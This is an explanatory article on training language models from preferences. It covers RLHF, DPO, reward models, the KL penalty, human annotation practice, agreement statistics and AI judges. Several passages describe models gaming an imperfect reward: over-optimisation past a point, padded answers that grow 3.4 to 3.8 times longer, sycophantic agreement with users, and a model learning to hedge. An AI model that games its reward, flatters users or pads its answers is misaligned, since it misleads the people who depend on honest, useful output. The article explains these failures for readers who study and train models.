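# Choosing how to train a language model from preferences: human labels, reward models, self-critique and repeated data improvement

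## What preference learning is and which choices it requires

Preference learning is a family of methods that train a language model on judgements about which answers are better. It normally follows two other stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to questions and instructions. The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had trained the model using RLHF.

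### Why comparisons as well as examples

A language model can learn much of how to answer questions by imitating example answers. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking a freshly pretrained model for the capital of France. The model may continue with more questions about capitals, as a list of quiz questions would. After fine-tuning on example answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

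But someone has to write every example, and good ones are slow and expensive to produce. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Many people who could not write a decent poem about a goldfish could still choose the better of two.

An example can also express only so much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), lists safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the qualities that are hard to capture in a single correct response. Training on one polite answer makes its particular words more likely but doesn't indicate which of its features mattered. A pair of answers, one preferred to the other, narrows this down a little because the two differ in only some respects. It also includes an answer to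 avoid, which pure imitation never supplies.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) convinced most people of the value of preference learning. It describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to 33,000 prompts. About 73% of the time, labellers preferred the finished model's answers to those of a model trained only on the examples. Comparisons therefore added a lot on top of examples, but the finished model was also trained on more human data in total, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the type of data and how much from the amount. The examples were still needed, because the model learned from them before it was trained on comparisons.

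A comparison still gives limited information. Lambert stresses that the better answer in a pair may not be correct, and both may be wrong. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), another survey, adds that a choice without a stated reason does not show whether it was based on accuracy, style or safety.

Some tasks need no such judgement because a program can check the output, for example by running code against tests or comparing a final answer with the known result. Developers can then use the outcome directly as the reward. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preferences matter most where no such check exists, as with advice, explanation, tone or fiction.

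### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the **policy**, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and training shifts that distribution. The **reference model** is a fixed copy of the model from which training starts, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The policy should not move too far from it during training.

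The loop starts with prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from requests that customers typed into an OpenAI test page, and had labellers write the rest. A model then produces two or more answers to each prompt. The answers can differ because the model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens.

A person or an AI judge then reads the answers and picks the better one. An AI judge is a language model that its developers have prompted or trained for this task. The result is a **preference pair**, which is one prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A judge can also rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The pairs make up the dataset.

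Developers can use the pairs in two ways. In RLHF, they train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. The policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers, and the 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. Direct preference training instead updates the policy on the pairs themselves. Its best-known version is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the RLHF objective so that it doesn't require a separate reward model.

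Training can end there, or the updated policy can produce new answers for a new set of judgements, a cycle called a round. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the cycle can be repeated, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, training leading models involves many rounds as of 2026.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

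A reward model has to turn choices into numbers, and for that it needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

If the first answer scores 2.0 and the second scores 1.0, the predicted probability that the first wins is exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.0)), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

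In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the training procedure looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores enters the formula, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. As Liu and colleagues put it, pairwise data identify only differences. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores can't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, because the data contain no comparisons across prompts.

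The assumption is convenient but not quite true. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two ways it fails. First, a person's preferences can be circular. A reader might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone, and no three scores can represent all of those preferences. Second, people differ from one another. If half of the annotators strongly want a blunt answer and half strongly want a gentle one, their pooled choices look the same as if everyone were indifferent, and the fitted scores are equal.

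### Raising the score without drifting: the KL penalty

The reward model learned from a limited set of answers and is reliable only for answers somewhat like them. A policy trained without restraint to maximize the reward model's scores can drift into text that scores well because the reward model is wrong about it. According to Rafailov and colleagues, restraint also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

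To restrain drift one has to measure it, and the standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or **KL divergence**:

KL(policy, reference) = the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions match. If a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each half the time, a policy that gives the first 90% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though practitioners often call it one. The direction used in RLHF heavily penalises a policy for favouring answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. Real prompts have far too many possible answers to list, so a training program estimates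 the divergence from samples by adding up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens under each model and taking the difference.

The objective of RLHF combines the two quantities:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the example with two answers, suppose the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the reference model gives each answer half the time, and β is 1. A policy that matches the reference model gets an average reward of 1.5 with no penalty. A policy that always gives the better answer gets a reward of 2.0 but a penalty of 0.69, for a lower total of 1.31. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time, for a total of 1.62. (This 73% matches the Bradley-Terry figure because the reference model splits evenly and β is 1.) If β is 0.1 instead, the penalty for the same drift is a tenth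 as large, and the best policy gives the better answer more than 99.99% of the time.

So a large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one lets it move further away to score higher. With no penalty, as Raheja and Pochhi note, the best policy under this objective always gives the single top-scoring answer and drops whatever a minority of annotators preferred. DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss contains the same β and reference model.

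### Four choices, and a fifth that depends on them

Anyone planning a training run has to decide whether people or an AI will judge the model's answers. Human labels cost more, while an AI judge has its own systematic errors, and a project can use both. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness and had a language model decide which answers were less harmful, guided by a short list of written principles.

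Another choice is whether to train a reward model. DPO does not use one, and reinforcement learning can also work without one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the preferences, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The basic recipe trains a reward model on those preferences. In a direct variant, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the rating serves as the reward.

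A third decision is how far the model should judge itself. In Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers before the preference-pair stage. Self-rewarding models go further and grade their own answers to produce the pairs. The difference between outside judgement and self-judgement can be small. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model as the policy at the start of training.

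The fourth choice is whether to train on a fixed set of preference pairs or update the data during training. A team that updates the data can gather answers from the current policy (on-policy data) and remove or relabel bad pairs between rounds. Iterative DPO, for example, alternates between making new pairs with the current policy and running DPO on them.

When to stop training can only be settled after the other four choices, because it depends on all of them. Training raises a score that stands in for human judgement. Past some point, the score can keep rising while the answers get no better or get worse, which is called over-optimisation. How soon this happens depends on the judge, the reward model if there is one, β and how fresh the data are.

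The table shows where the best-known methods stand in their basic form.

| Method | Who judges | Separate reward model? | Self-judgement | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People | Yes | None | Often collected once; further rounds possible |
| DPO | People | No | None | Fixed dataset |
| RLAIF | AI judge | Yes, except in the direct variant | Only if judge and policy are the same model | Labelled once |
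| Constitutional AI | AI judge for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Yes | Model criticises and revises its answers first | Labelled once, after the revision stage |
| Self-rewarding models | The policy | No | Full | New pairs each round |
| Iterative DPO | Any judge, often a reward model | Not for the update; often for labelling pairs | None required | New pairs each round |

The last column is easy to misread for RLHF because the policy generates new answers throughout reinforcement learning, but the reward model that scores them was trained on older comparisons, usually of answers from the initial policy. Lee and colleagues describe such a reward model as going "stale" because the policy's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data as the policy changes.

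The rows are also less fixed than their names suggest. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that the choice of algorithm is separate from the choice of whether to train on fresh data. DPO is known as a method for fixed datasets, but it also works on new answers if a judge is available to compare them, which is called iterative DPO.

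Surveys divide the field in other ways. Gao and colleagues use four elements: model, data, feedback and algorithm. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* sorts methods by the form of the feedback, which can be an ordering, a rating or a comment in words. Raheja and Pochhi sort them by the preference model (Bradley-Terry or an alternative), the form of regularisation (the KL penalty or a substitute) and the distribution of the data. Their scheme is good for explaining why two loss functions behave differently. But it doesn't classify methods by who made the judgements, because the loss function is the same whether a label comes from a paid expert or a language model. The two kinds of label still differ greatly in cost and in the mistakes they contain.

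## Collecting comparisons from human annotators

People were the first source of preference labels, and they are still more expensive than the alternatives. A team that wants human comparisons has to choose prompts, hire annotators, write instructions and decide what form the judgements will take, and any of these decisions can affect the trained model. OpenAI described its procedure for InstructGPT in unusual detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer effort at the chip company NVIDIA, which released 40,476 labelled comparisons for anyone to use.

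### Prompts and answers

Labellers wrote their own instructions for the first InstructGPT models because customers were not yet sending many. Customers later supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to train the reward model. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one user. It also put all of each user's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so that a model could not score well by learning one customer's habits.

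A model can respond poorly to kinds of prompts that were rare or missing in its training. When InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few of its training prompts contained a false premise. NVIDIA instructed its annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so its comparisons give a model no direct guidance on those subjects.

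The choice of answers also matters, because it determines how hard the judgements are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI project, found that researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time when both summaries were varied samples from the same policy. They agreed about 80% of the time when a person had written one of the summaries. An agreement rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the people, and a project can raise its rate by picking easy pairs. But a dataset of easy pairs contains few of the close comparisons that a reward model will later have to judge. Wang and colleagues drew their answers from 17 models and always paired answers from two different ones.

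### Recruiting and testing annotators

OpenAI hired its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. Such a test selects people who already judge as the researchers do. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a rough cutoff of 6 out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. Among the 19 labellers who answered a survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%), and three quarters were under 35.

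Because there were so few labellers, the model could have picked up their particular tastes. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test or labelled any of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the first group did. They also agreed with one another more often (77.3%) than the screened labellers did (72.6%), so the screening did not clearly improve consistency. In another check, reward models trained on data from four fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining labellers' choices 69.6% of the time. The drop in accuracy is small, but all the labellers worked from the same company's instructions.

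NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and code prompts, and Translated, a translation company, supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed work experience in software engineering. Expertise also changed where the labels came from. Annotators in the United States made up 57% of the general group but only 25% of the code group, while those in India and Egypt made up another 35% of the code group.

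### Writing the instructions

OpenAI asked its labellers to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for something dangerous. The labellers put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Instructions to labellers can also have side effects. OpenAI's instructions encouraged them to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues think the labellers may have rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to reward it too.

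NVIDIA's guidelines, which run to several pages, asked annotators to rate each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before choosing between the two. Annotators could use a search engine to check facts but not an AI system. If they had copied a chatbot's opinion, NVIDIA would have been paying human prices for AI labels. For code, they also had to consider comments and coding style. A reward model trained only on these code comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while one trained only on the science comparisons scored 66.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the benchmark tests only whether code works, whereas their annotators also judged whether people could read it. If so, the code labels are wrong for a project that needs only working code, even though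 they weren't careless.

Annotators can keep such criteria apart by following several rules and giving a separate preference for each, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. Each pair then needs one judgement per rule.

### Choosing a format

The simplest judgement is a choice between two answers, but there are several alternatives.

| Format | What the label carries | What it costs |
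|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | Which is better, but not by how much or whether both are bad | Reading two answers for one yes-or-no fact |
| Graded choice | Which is better and by how much | Slightly more thought; people use the grades differently |
| Ranking of several | A direction for every pair in the list | Reading and ordering many answers; the pairs overlap |
| Rating of one answer | A level of quality, in principle comparable across prompts | One answer to read, but people's scales need calibrating |
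| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer | Least effort; no degrees and no comparison |
| Written comment | Reasons, and sometimes the location of an error | Most effort to write and to turn into a training signal |

Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, their reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, meaning it learned the particular examples too closely. Processing all the pairs from each prompt together solved the problem and took less computation.

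Unlike a forced choice, ratings can show that both answers are bad, but people use rating scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two formats on judgements of aesthetic quality. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of each annotator's ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Rankings built from pairwise choices matched the group's consensus better, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

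Correlation can hide the fact that some annotators score everything higher than others, because it ignores differences in their average ratings. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of benchmarks for emotional text in several languages, three annotators gave average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their ratings correlated at about 0.17, which the researchers first took for low but positive agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, accounts for these differences and was only 0.014. Subtracting each annotator's average would not have solved the problem, because the annotators also disagreed about which of the eight systems were better.

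Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as secondary data. Graded preference scales differ in whether they allow a tie. The scale for Anthropic's early Claude models had eight points and no midpoint, while the public comparison site LMArena has used five points with a tie in the centre. A tie option means people don't have to invent a preference, but some use it often. In the aesthetics study, annotators marked between 0% and 26% of pairs as ties, and those who marked more ties agreed less with the consensus.

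A thumbs up or down rates a single response, so a product can collect it from users during normal use, and methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization can train on it directly. Annotators can also write comments, though Lambert notes that few projects use them extensively for training. Comments can still help a team understand its labels. NVIDIA, for example, required annotators to explain each choice in a sentence or two. About half of the explanations contained words related to correctness, about half contained words related to clarity, and 31% mentioned length or detail.

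### Quality checks that also remove dissent

OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, to save money. NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). It discarded a pair if anyone said neither answer was valid. For each remaining pair, it averaged the three judgements closest to one another, or dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

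After this filtering, Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the weighted version penalises large differences more than small ones. Because this kappa was calculated on the filtered data, we can infer little from it about how often the annotators agreed before filtering. If five people give −2, −2, +2, +2 and +2, the procedure keeps the three +2s and records perfect agreement, although two of the five clearly preferred the other answer. The kappa also isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%, which is a plain percentage of matching choices.

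Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement, an alternative to removing labels, did not help. Discussing comparisons with each other did help researchers, who reached about 95% agreement. Discussion is too slow for tens of thousands of pairs, but a team could use it for a small test set.

### What 73% agreement means

An agreement rate of 73% sounds poor when coin-flipping would give 50%. It looks better under a simple assumption, that every pair has one right answer and each annotator independently picks it with probability *p*. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

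*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is *p* = 0.84, so each annotator is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.93

Three votes therefore cut the error rate from 16% to 7%, and five would cut it to about 3%, which is a reason to pay several people to label the same pair.

Results from the summarisation project give the arithmetic some support. A single labeller agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. The formula predicts 78% for the majority vote if researchers and labellers are equally accurate and err independently.

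But the agreement rate can't distinguish carelessness from a difference in values. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and on every pair 84% of people prefer one answer while 16% prefer the other. Two random annotators again agree 73% of the time, and a majority of three again sides with the larger group 93% of the time. But the 93% is now the chance of outvoting the minority, and adding votes raises that chance.

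Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. An even split in anonymous forced choices, like the one between the blunt and gentle answers in the Bradley-Terry example, can mean that two groups firmly disagree, that everyone finds the answers equal, or that each person's judgement wavers. A larger dataset of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because the choices reveal only the average preference. The distinction matters because wavering calls for more votes, a firm split may call for different models or settings for different users, and a tie suggests dropping the pair or asking a better question.

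Saravanan and colleagues show that a team needs two changes to its collection to distinguish wavering, lasting differences between annotators, and ties. First, the team can ask some annotators the same question again later. If two different people disagree 27% of the time and the same person contradicts an earlier answer 27% of the time, the disagreement is all wavering. If people contradict themselves only 10% of the time, the remaining 17 points come from lasting differences between them. Second, the team can let annotators decline to choose, which reveals the ties.

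Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations. The simulations used 512 anonymous labels for each comparison, while real projects have a handful. A real team could still estimate how much lasting disagreement its dataset contains overall by asking annotators a sample of questions twice, though it wouldn't learn which pairs they lastingly disagree on. It would have to wait long enough between the two rounds for people to forget their first answers.

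Averages can also hide where annotators disagree. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined human ratings of software documentation and code. On nearly half of the commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program), the highest and lowest of six ratings differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. The average of such ratings may not match any annotator's view. Ouyang and colleagues write that when a text mostly affects a minority group, a developer may want to give that group's labels more weight. This requires a record of who gave each label, which anonymous pairs lack.

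### Mistakes that annotators share

Voting also fails if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose the worse answer in one pair out of ten is polished enough to fool everybody, and each annotator is right 82% of the time on the rest. Annotators still agree 73% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right only 82% of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

Length is the easiest possible bias to measure. In NVIDIA's general comparisons, preferred answers were 8.7% longer than rejected ones. The gap was 10.6% for science, 19.4% for code and 3.6% for languages other than English. Relative differences in formatting were larger, with preferred general answers having almost three times as many headings and one and a half times as many bold phrases. Some of this is surely legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful information and headings can make it easier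 to read. The raw gaps therefore don't measure the bias exactly. Under the guidelines, however, length should usually not affect the choice, and the shorter answer should win a tie.

Training can amplify small biases in the comparisons. Wang and colleagues built a reward model from the English comparisons and tested it on pairs in which one answer was correct. It chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was padded. They then trained a language model against this reward model, and its answers became 3.4 to 3.8 times as long. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a text format for music, the language model added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composers. GPT-4 Turbo's rating of the model's answers on one benchmark rose from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10, but an AI judge may also favor long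 answers, so the higher rating doesn't show that readers wanted them.

Annotators may also favour an answer because it sounds confident or because it agrees with an opinion in the user's question. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model learns to agree with users in this way. Neither HelpSteer3 nor InstructGPT measured these biases, and confidence and agreement are harder to count than headings. A team can test for these biases by showing annotators the same content in confident and hesitant versions, or by attaching the same pair of answers to questions that express opposite opinions. Correcting for a bias can overshoot, as in the pumpkin example.

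These problems are usually blamed on cheap labelling, and there is evidence that better instructions, experts and tools can reduce them. The Chinese company Skywork found that search tools and detailed guidelines made human labels more valuable. Reward models trained from the same base model scored 73.7% on JudgeBench with NVIDIA's English comparisons and 65% to 69% with three other datasets. The datasets also differ in size, prompts and answers, so the gain isn't all due to the annotators. NVIDIA's annotators still favoured longer answers despite its instructions, most strongly in the code group, where every annotator had professional experience. Search tools can help annotators catch false claims, but not judge how much detail the person asking wanted.

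### What human labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a human label for a short summary cost $0.67 and a label from GPT-4 cost $0.06. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words and excludes the cost of training annotators. Prices for AI models have changed a lot since then, so the ratio is mainly of historical interest.

Longer material costs more to label. The average NVIDIA comparison is about 1,000 words long, including the preceding conversation and both answers. At the same rate, one label would cost about $2.20, and three to five labels would cost $7 to $11. Labeling 40,000 comparisons three to five times each would therefore cost roughly $270,000 to $450,000, excluding extra pay for specialists and the cost of pairs that the filters removed. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says that buyers throw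 out much of the first batches while they work out what they want. A small paid pilot with repeated questions and a few different formats is a cheaper way to work that out.

A team can also pay annotators to label only selected comparisons. In experiments for *RLTHF* (2025), human labels on only 6–7% of the comparisons, combined with AI labels, gave better results than human labels on all of them.

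## Using AI judges, alone or combined with human labels

An AI judge can replace human annotators, or it can label most pairs while people label a few. Either way, its value depends on how often it picks the answer people would. The kind of mistakes it makes also matters, because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, while the trained model learns a consistent bias.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

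The judge receives a prompt containing the task, the criteria, the user's request and the two answers. Lee and colleagues began their prompt with instructions, sometimes added a few worked examples, then gave the two answers and ended with a line such as "Preferred Response=", so the next token should be "1" or "2". They took the model's probability for each of these tokens and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, which shows how close the choice was. A reward model can train on it directly.

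Language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and average the results. If the judge gives answer A a 0.9 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.65. If the judge responds only to position, giving 0.8 to whichever answer comes first, the label is 0.5, a tie. Swapping can't remove a bias toward some feature of the answer itself, such as its length or its similarity to the judge's own writing.

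Lee and colleagues compared their AI judge's choices with existing human labels. On summaries, the size of the judge affected agreement more than the wording of the prompt. Switching from the simplest prompt to the best one for each task raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% on summary pairs, from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness pairs and from 69.4% to 72.1% on harmlessness pairs. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing helped with summaries, but eight worked examples lowered agreement to 69.8%. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model matched people on 78.0% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 62.7%.

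The judge's 78% agreement with human labels is slightly higher than the 73–77% agreement among human annotators in the same summary dataset, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on summary pairs where the human annotator had been very confident, and those pairs are probably easier than average.

### RLAIF against RLHF in 2023

Constitutional AI combined AI and human labels without testing whether one kind could replace the other. Lee and colleagues tested this by training one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2. They then used each reward model to train a policy that started from the smallest PaLM 2, and human evaluators ranked the policies' answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won. "Fine-tuned" means the model before reinforcement learning.

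| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF against fine-tuned | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against fine-tuned | 71% | 63% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with the smallest judge against fine-tuned | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring with the smallest judge against fine-tuned | 74% | 66% |

RLAIF and RLHF were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. Evaluators rated each answer separately for harmlessness and judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the fine-tuned model. Both kinds of training made answers longer, which may have swayed the evaluators, but both policies still beat the fine-tuned model after a correction for length.

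In the direct variant in the last row, the program averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it. An answer with a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 scores 8.4. Evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with direct scoring 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some of the judge's information when it learns to imitate the judge, and that direct scoring also avoids a stale reward model. Direct scoring requires a call to the judge for every answer during training.

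The smallest judge's labels matched people's choices 15 percentage points less often than the largest judge's, but the resulting policy's win rate was, surprisingly, only three points lower, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A reward model can learn a fair amount from noisy labels if the noise has no consistent direction. Label quality still matters, because in a separate test of two policies, the one trained on labels closer to people's choices did significantly better.

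These experiments used 2023 models and fairly simple tasks. Lee and colleagues also found that combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone, so simply pooling the two may help little.

### How closely current judges match people

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but measuring a judge fairly against people is difficult. Many studies combine several people's ratings into one label and count how often the judge agrees with it. This pooled label is less noisy than any one person's rating. The annotators described earlier are each right 84% of the time and agree with one another 73% of the time. A judge that is also right 84% of the time, with independent errors, agrees with the majority vote of three such annotators 79% of the time. The judge therefore appears six points better than the annotators, although it is equally accurate. A fair test leaves one person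 out of the panel and compares both that person and the judge with the pooled label of the others.

He and colleagues applied this test to ratings of software texts, including ratings of how well a commit message explains the reason for a change. On the messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, while people's agreement with one another was only 0.40. But when one person was left out and compared with the rest of the panel, agreement was 0.57, and the difference between 0.63 and 0.57 was not statistically significant.

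Selecting disputed items can also give an AI judge a false advantage over people. An item counts as disputed because the people on the panel happened to disagree, so their measured agreement on such items is bound to be low, whereas the judge's answers don't affect which items are selected. When a study by He and colleagues replaced the judge with a person left out of the panel on disputed code summaries, that person also appeared to beat the panel, by a wider margin than GPT-4-turbo did.

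When He and colleagues counted all the items, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 fell short of the fair human baseline on every criterion. On explaining the reason for a change, the models scored 0.60 to 0.64, while a left-out person scored 0.78. On the readability of code, the models scored 0.17 to 0.19 and a person scored 0.40. The models were also no more consistent with people than the older judges from the original studies. All of these judges rated single texts, and a judge can lose agreement on such ratings just by being stricter than people, so the gap might be smaller for choices between two answers.

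In a much larger comparison, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairwise choices, using 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. On the held-out test pairs, the judges picked the answer that the dataset marks as better 66.5% of the time on average. This figure is only a rough guide to agreement with people, because some of the datasets take their labels from AI models or benchmark rules.

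Cao and colleagues also asked the judges narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer or more detailed. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of these questions. For one request about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the better answer, though all 19 found one answer more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much each quality should count. Some of it is about the qualities themselves, since judges who picked different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time.

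If the weighting is wrong, a few labels can adjust it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's answers to the narrow questions and used the labels in each dataset to fit new weights for 87 qualities. With all the training labels, average agreement rose to 72.0%. With only 256 labels per dataset, the four judges in a smaller test gained 1.7 to 4.1 points and did better than when fine-tuned on the same labels. Asking about all 87 qualities in both orders takes 174 calls per pair, so a team would probably want to keep only the most influential qualities.

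AI judges have particular trouble with very similar answers. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each pair contained the same answer with the same advertisement in a different place. Even the most stable of eight frontier judges reversed about a quarter of its choices when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. After training on human comparisons, a small model, Qwen3-8B, predicted new human choices better than any of the eight judges, so the human choices did follow a pattern. Anyone who already judges each pair in both orders can count the reversals without further judging, and a high count suggests that the judge can't tell the answers apart.

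### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Since judges do well on some pairs and poorly on others, a team can save its human labels for the pairs the judge is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* describes a method developed at Microsoft for finding these pairs. GPT-4o first labels every pair, using a description of the task and the criteria. The team then trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to score both answers in each pair. For each pair, the team subtracts the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from the score of the answer GPT-4o chose.

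A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern the reward model learned from the whole dataset. A gap near zero means the model scores the two answers about equally, and a negative gap means it scores the rejected answer higher. The team sorts the pairs by gap and uses the bends in the resulting curve as rough boundaries between reliable and doubtful labels. They reverse the labels with the most negative gaps without human review. Human labelling starts with the pairs just above those, where the gaps are still low.

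The next reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs and the AI-labelled pairs with large gaps, leaving out many of the uncertain pairs in between. The procedure repeats each human-labelled pair four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. The new reward model scores all the pairs again, people label another batch, and the cycle repeats. Microsoft's team ran this on a random quarter of each dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter in each cycle. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset for DPO.

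GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations. With human labels for 6% of the full dataset, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs reached 89.6%. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

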